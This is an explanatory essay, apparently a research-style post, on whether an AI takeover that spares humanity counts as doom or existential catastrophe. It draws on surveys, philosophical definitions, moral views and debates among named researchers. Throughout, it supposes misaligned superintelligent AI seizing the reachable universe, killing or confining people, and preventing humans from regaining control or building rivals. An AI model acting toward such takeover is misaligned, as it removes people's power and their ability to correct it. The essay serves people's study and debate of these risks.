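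Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures do not assume a takeover. If one happens, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

He doesn't show how he got the 89%, but it follows if all the takeovers are in his first two groups, which make up 37% of cases, and half of people die on average in the middle group, giving (29 + 4)/37. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If ten of the remaining 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the average would fall to 33/47, or about 70%.

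### Surveys and polls

The largest surveys of AI researchers can't show how likely sparing is, because they ask about extinction and loss of control together. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Scientific American* criticised this framing in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

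A researcher who answered 10% might have meant a 9% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that people survive but are disempowered, or the reverse. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on which wording AI Impacts used, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and about 10% responded. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the combined question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less in those venues than they used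 to. It also warns that even experts may not be accurate about an unprecedented risk.

Estimates can vary greatly depending on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and also to the change in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

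Some forecasts are about extinction alone, but most of these don't assume a takeover either. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, and that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reports. Someone could agree with his 10% because they think a takeover is likely but usually survivable, or unlikely but nearly always fatal.

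One of the *quick polls on agi doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked for the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. Another asked for the probability of disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median answer was 15% for both. About 80% of the 21 people who answered a separate question about definitions did not consider disempowerment to be "doom".

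If every catastrophe in the poll involved a takeover, equal medians would suggest that about half of takeovers avoid mass death, which is close to Christiano's estimate. But only 12 people answered the question about catastrophe, and some of the later polls had between five and seven responses. Disempowerment could also include people gradually losing influence to AIs without the AIs seizing power. One respondent who had this possibility in mind put catastrophe at 15% and disempowerment at 60%, so four out of five such futures would avoid mass death.

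## Whether losing the stars is an existential catastrophe

Philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future use the term "existential catastrophe" more often than "doom", and they defined it broadly enough to include futures in which nobody dies. Whether it includes a future in which an AI takes over the universe but spares humanity depends mainly on how much the rest of the universe would have been worth.

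### What the definitions count

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. His best-known definition, quoted by Torres (2015) in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, is a risk that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom also described these risks as global and terminal, though a terminal outcome doesn't have to be fatal. His examples for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and those for a whole people include genocide and permanent enslavement.

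*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) sets out a later version of the theory, with four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity could go extinct early. It could survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. It could reach maturity in a "flawed realization", where it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and nobody can fix this. Or it could reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

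It isn't obvious which of Bostrom's categories a spared humanity falls into, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He chose this broad meaning because our descendants could stop being *Homo sapiens* without that being a disaster. But as a commenter on LessWrong has pointed out, an AI built on Earth also seems to be Earth-originating intelligent life. If only humans and their willing successors count, people the AI kept at a low level of technology would never reach maturity. If the AI counts too, then Earth-originating life has reached maturity, and the question is whether it is doing anything valuable. Bostrom's own example of a flawed realization is a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological life, creating great wealth but leaving no one to enjoy it. A paperclip maximizer that left a small reserve for humans would come close to this.

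Bostrom calls a flawed future "dismal" if it realises only a small part of the possible value, so the people in the reserve could be perfectly happy in a future that he would call dismal.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition and asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, a takeover would hardly reduce it, since there would always be some tiny chance that the AI broke down and people inherited everything. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, but she thinks the dictatorship should still count as an existential catastrophe.

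Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Greaves rejects this definition, since many existential catastrophes are catastrophic precisely because people would not act wisely. If humanity had already lost all power to an AI, acting wisely would probably not help much anyway.

She prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where the whole of that value is what would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. In symbols, the event is a catastrophe if

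E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)],

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves says α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise discusses how much potential must be destroyed.

To apply this to sparing, let extinction be worth 0, full human control of the reachable universe 1, and a spared humanity v. Suppose that, before anyone builds the AI, there is a 50% chance of full control, a 25% chance of sparing and a 25% chance of extinction. The expected value is then 0.5 + 0.25v. A takeover in which the AI spares everyone is an existential catastrophe at the 90% threshold if v is below about 0.05, and at the 50% threshold if v is below about 0.29. If v is above two-thirds, the outcome is worth more than the expected value beforehand, so it isn't a loss.

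Oddly, whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe by this measure depends on how good humanity's prospects were. If extinction had been almost certain, even a modest reserve for humans could count as good news. But v matters much more, and people with different moral views give it very different values.

### The same future on four moral views

Suppose the AI lets humanity keep a billionth of the reachable universe permanently and live there in comfort. By Ord's estimates, that is about 20 galaxies with at least a trillion stars, or more than 100 stars for each person alive today. Most optimists expect far less. An AI that gave up a billionth of its resources to spare people might leave them only Earth, because most of what it gave up would be galaxies that moved out of its reach while it was delayed. It is therefore worth comparing a billionth of the reachable universe with Earth alone.

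On a linear view, v equals humanity's share of the resources if the AI's use of the rest is worth nothing. A billionth of the universe is worth a billionth of full control. Earth alone, measured by its sunlight, is worth about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of full control. Both are worth barely more than extinction.

The linear view follows if, as Bostrom assumes, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it doesn't matter when a life happens or whether the person already exists. He estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth if it stayed habitable for another billion years and supported a billion people at a time. Drawing on his 2003 paper and assuming that most future minds run on computers, he estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. On these figures, a billion happy years on Earth would be about one part in 10³⁶ of what was possible.

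Derek Parfit's well-known argument about extinction, which Bostrom quotes, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history, which could otherwise continue on Earth for a billion years or more. Sparing Earth would therefore save nearly everything that matters in this version of the argument. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a future that includes the stars, and sparing Earth would save almost none of that future.

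On a logarithmic view, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the calculation needs a starting point. One option is to value resources r at log(1 + r/r₀), where r₀ is some basic amount. If r₀ is all the sunlight that reaches Earth, then a billionth of the universe (about 20 galaxies) is worth 69% of full control, and Earth alone is worth 1%. If r₀ is only the 10 kilowatts of sunlight needed to grow one person's food, the figures are 79% and 31%. The choice of r₀ therefore affects the value of Earth much more than the value of 20 galaxies.

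Value could also level off completely. Suppose it rises in proportion to resources until humanity has ten star systems, and more than that adds nothing. Then keeping 20 galaxies would be as good as keeping the whole universe. But Earth receives less than a billionth of one star's light, so keeping only Earth would be almost as bad as extinction. Even if a few star systems are enough, Earth alone might be far from enough.

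The last view counts only people who are alive now. If they all survive and can live as they like, Earth alone, 20 galaxies and full control are about equally good, and extinction is the only terrible outcome.

| Moral view | Extinction | Earth alone | A billionth of the universe | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 0.01 to 0.31 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 1 |
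| Levels off at ten star systems | 0 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1 |
| Only people alive now | 0 | About 1 | About 1 | 1 |

These differences affect what is worth doing. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover, and that the AI would then kill everyone. One project would lower the chance to 19%. Another would leave it at 20% but ensure that the AI left humanity a billionth of the universe. On the linear view, the first project adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the first is 50 million times better. The second is about 14 times better on the logarithmic view and 20 times better on the other two. Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore focus almost entirely on whether the AI spares people, which someone with linear values should more or less ignore.

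The same split affects how long humanity should wait before building such an AI. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that humanity could take as long as 1,000 years to prepare and then get far more than the sliver an AI might leave it. By Ord's figures, waiting 1,000 years would put about one in 5 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. With linear values, the wait is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one in 5 million. But everyone alive today would probably die during the wait. Nesov thinks the remaining arguments for haste mostly depend on putting the health and longer lives of people alive now ahead of the rest of humanity's future.

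### Whether value levels off

The main reason to think value is linear is that a person's life doesn't seem to matter less because many other people live far away. Saving a drowning child, for example, seems just as important however many happy children live in other galaxies. And if value levelled off as the total amount of good in the universe grew, a few flourishing alien civilisations could make everything on Earth nearly worthless. Applying the limit only to what humanity achieves avoids this problem, but supporters of that view then have to explain why it should matter who achieved it.

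The main reason to think value levels off is that repeating much of what people care about adds little value. Discovering a proof twice adds little to discovering it once, and a million identical civilisations might not be a million times better than one. Most people also want their families to be safe and their own country or culture to continue, and don't act as though they wanted as many happy people as possible.

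Bostrom mentions a view of this last kind, from the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. The project includes a more just society, the search for knowledge, artistic traditions and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Bostrom uses this view as a further reason to prevent existential catastrophes, since they would end the project or drastically limit it. But people living only on Earth could continue most of what Adams lists. The search for knowledge would perhaps suffer most, if the AI had already found all the answers.

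The stars can still matter even if only people alive now count. Bostrom points out that if people become uploads, the amount of life available to them is proportional to the resources they control. He estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or about 10⁴⁴ years for each of 8 billion people. With a billionth of the resources, each would get about 10³⁵ years. Someone who valued every extra year of their own life equally would then lose all but a billionth of their life's possible value, as on the linear view. But hardly anyone cares about the difference between 10³⁵ and 10⁴⁴ years.

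Many people hold more than one of these views at once. Matolcsi's plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* would give up several planets in one world to save one in another, which he says is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible sum of welfare. He has become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, but he still gives a lot of weight to common-sense morality, and on that view he doesn't want a takeover because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He calls the two sides factions in an "inner moral parliament", and he designed the plan for the common-sense faction because it doesn't appeal to the utilitarian one. The plan asks the AI to leave people physically alive and let the next generation grow up and have children, rather than to make the best possible use of Earth.

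The result depends heavily on how Matolcsi combines the two factions. In a parliament where each faction had half the votes and scored every future between 0 and 1, a future in which the AI spares humanity would score about a half. If he instead counted everything in lives, with one total for both factions, the 8 billion people alive now would be negligible beside 10⁵² possible ones, and the utilitarian faction would always win. People who are unsure about morality have no agreed way to choose between these methods. The parliament seems to better describe what Matolcsi wants, since he wants to save his friends even though he can imagine a much larger good.

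### What the AI does with the rest

These scores assume that everything outside humanity's share is worthless. Let a be the average value the AI gets from resources compared with what humans would get from them, and s be humanity's share. With linear value, the future is worth

s + (1 − s) × a.

If s is a billionth and a is 1%, the future is worth about 1% of full control, and the AI's part contributes 10 million times as much as the human part. If a is 60%, Greaves's definition would probably not count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, however few humans survived. She says in a footnote that even an AI without feelings could replace humanity without causing an existential catastrophe, if it then created large numbers of beings whose lives went very well.

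Christiano and Soares disagreed about how to imagine the AI's goals. Stories about paperclips can suggest that a takeover would leave nothing of value. Christiano described an opposing view, on which "paperclips" stand for strange and varied desires that mean nothing to humans but came from the same kind of messy process that produced human desires. Humans might have reason to respect the AI's wishes, since the positions could have been reversed. On this view, it would still be better if human wishes shaped the universe, but that would not justify doing whatever it took, and certainly not keeping AIs as slaves forever. Soares thought that such strange desires could still be worthless. Christiano replied that Soares's stories were persuasive largely because they gave the AI silly, simple goals and had it kill everyone along the way.

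Christiano's reply removes a bad reason for thinking a is zero, but strange desires can be complicated and still produce nothing good.

One commenter argued that an AI that spares humanity will probably do broadly good things elsewhere too, because its values can't be completely alien if it has concluded that the best use of the solar system is as a home for humans. This is reasonable if the AI spared people because it cared about them a good deal, but not if it spared them in exchange for planets or because it thought simulators were watching. Even a slightly kind AI might devote only a billionth of its resources to being kind and use the rest for something worthless.

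The AI could also make the universe worse than an empty one. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that an AI with distorted goals about humans, left over from its training, might produce a universe that was somewhat bad on balance, though probably much less bad than one designed to contain as much suffering as possible. If a were −1%, the suffering would outweigh humanity's billionth by 10 million to one. Someone who thinks that the value of good things levels off as their number grows, but the badness of suffering doesn't, would have even more reason to worry. They would consider 20 comfortable galaxies as good as a universe of happiness, but not enough to make up for suffering spread over 20 billion.

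The value of a can change how bad a takeover is without changing how much better it is for the AI to spare people than to kill them. If the AI would do the same things with the rest of the universe whether or not it spared people, a adds the same amount to both outcomes and cancels out when we compare them. Someone hopeful about what AIs would do therefore has less reason to fear a takeover but just as much reason to want people to survive it.

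### A ruler nobody can remove

Bostrom's example of a lifetime prison sentence suggests that losing control could be a terminal outcome in itself. A spared humanity with a whole planet, or 20 galaxies, would have far more freedom than a prisoner, but like a prisoner, it would depend entirely on someone else's decision to keep feeding and protecting it. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that some transitions to a permanent bad regime could happen with little or no bloodshed.

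Greaves's examples of dictatorship don't settle whether comfortable dependence is bad, because most people in them have grim lives and so obviously lose welfare. If welfare is all that matters, people who are as happy under an AI as they would have been without it lose nothing by being ruled. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could also count in principle, and self-government is a plausible candidate. Many people would not want to live under a dictator who couldn't be removed, even one who never gave an order they disliked.

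In a LessWrong discussion about AI and power, one commenter argued that Superman would in effect rule the Earth even if he only rescued people and caught criminals, because nobody could stop him from demanding more. Another replied that a powerful person isn't a ruler if he chooses not to intervene. That reply applies less well to an AI that took over, because the AI would have to intervene at least enough to stop people from building a rival.

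Nesov thinks that some such dependence is probably unavoidable. He expects that if humanity has a long future, superintelligences will govern it, whether or not they took power by force. He doesn't think this has to be coercive, and compares it to the laws of physics, which people obey completely without feeling coerced. He thinks a takeover is different because it leaves people very few resources. They could have excellent lives within those limits, but no individual could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the strongest AIs, and their civilisation would be among the smaller ones when the universe began to run short of energy.

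The comparison with physics is incomplete because an AI, unlike physics, has goals and can change its mind. A superintelligence that people could have designed to answer to them also differs from one that never has to. Bostrom gives a practical reason why this difference matters. We may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so it is important to keep the ability to learn better and change course. People the AI spared could keep learning, but they could act on what they learned only within their small share of the universe. They would lose even more if the AI also stopped them from changing themselves. Bostrom says that permanently ruling out any great change in human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

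The AI might not keep its side of the arrangement for long. Matolcsi asks for at least a billion years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the chance that the AI turned on humanity or stopped protecting it would have to average no more than about one in 10 billion a year. At one in a million a year, the arrangement would last about a million years on average and would almost certainly end long before a billion. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called the arrangement a fragile equilibrium, because humans would die out if the AI cared slightly less about them, and it would share real power with them if it cared slightly more. Nesov answers that AIs able to stop their own values from drifting could keep even a weak concern for humanity forever. A superintelligence might well manage this, but only if it wanted to preserve that concern along with its other goals.

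People might also eventually regain control. If value is linear, a 1% chance of getting the whole universe back would be worth 10 million times as much as the billionth they already had. Almost all the value of being spared would then come from this small chance. An AI that understood this would have good reason to keep people from regaining control. Greaves uses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, and regaining control would be one.

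Spared people might never know whether they had such a chance. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that is secretly permanent, so its subjects reasonably keep hoping for an overthrow that will never come. On her account, the takeover is the existential catastrophe, and a later discovery of the truth would only be evidence that it had already happened. The same would be true of people on a comfortable Earth who believed that the AI would one day give them the stars.

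### What people should be told

Whether losing the stars is a catastrophe also affects what researchers can honestly say in public. Shulman told Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares and Yudkowsky care more than most people about the galaxies, so a warning that everyone will die is convenient for them, because it gives others a strong reason to support the same policies. Shulman thought they should therefore check especially carefully whether the warning is true. If it is false, he said, giving it would be like a climate activist claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human being.

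Soares denied misleading anyone. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome was unlikely. The futures he found plausible all involved something he would call death, even if aliens or simulators brought people back afterwards. Most people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about deadly dangers without mentioning it, and he thought he could do the same.

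He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families. He agreed that many say so, but guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken. This is his weakest reply because, even if he is right, people hear the warning now and are entitled to know which of the two losses it is about. His comparison with the afterlife is better, but it works only if people are unlikely to survive without some kind of death in between, which Shulman disputed.

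Matolcsi advises talking about the takeover itself. He thinks most people already dislike the idea of AIs ruling them, and that it is easier to defend a warning about takeover than the claim that everyone will certainly die. Christiano similarly says that insisting on certain death gets pessimists into arguments where they look unreasonable. A researcher who followed this advice could still say that billions of people might die.

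Low estimates can mislead people too. Nesov's *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025) argues that someone can truthfully give a low probability of doom while expecting humanity to lose nearly everything. P(doom) commonly means the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of extinction, and x-risk means existential risk. In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone gains support for an ambitious claim (the bailey) but retreats to a more modest one (the motte) when challenged. Here, the modest claim is that disasters on the scale of extinction are unlikely, and the ambitious one is that humanity will probably keep most of its potential.

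Nesov points out that a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The difference of 70–78% would be futures of what he calls permanent disempowerment, in which AIs take almost all of the reachable universe and people survive on what is left. As an example of unclear usage, he cites Ben Mann of Anthropic, who said in an interview that his probability of x-risk was 0–10%. This is a fairly ordinary estimate if Mann meant extinction, but Nesov thinks it is an unusual one if he meant Bostrom's definition, because it implies that AIs are unlikely to end up with most of the universe.

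Several commenters thought Bostrom's term was the problem. One said that people call a war "existential" for a country when it could destroy the country, not when it could limit its future growth, and that most people judge the future by comparing it with what they have now. Another pointed out that a future with 1% of humanity's potential could still be unbelievably good. That commenter usually reserves "existential catastrophe" for the loss of more than 99.999% of humanity's potential, and suggested measuring futures against the present instead, calling a future extremely disappointing if it contained no more than 1,000 times the value of the happiest billion lives in 2024. A billion comfortable years on Earth could easily exceed that threshold and still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

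These objections match how people ordinarily use the words, but changing the definition would still leave one kind of loss less visible than the other. Nesov recommends dropping the word "doom" and stating one's view of permanent disempowerment separately from the chance of extinction. People who care mainly about survival and people who care mainly about the stars could then each find the estimate they need. Separate statements would also help with cases in between, such as an AI that lets people survive but cruelly alters or confines them.

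Greenblatt doubts that the extinction number should change much in practice. In his notes for Redwood Research, he also says that, on typical views, whether people expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of humanity shouldn't much affect what they do. The survivors would have lost their power either way, and the future would probably be much less good. If value is linear, he is clearly right, because the deaths are a tiny part of the loss.

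His argument is weaker for people who care only about those alive now. If there is a 20% chance of a takeover, the two figures imply a 5% or 18% chance that AI would kill an average person. Both risks are terrible and would justify a great deal of effort to prevent a takeover. But someone who thought that advanced AI would otherwise save 10% of living people from an early death could reasonably accept a 5% risk and refuse an 18% one.
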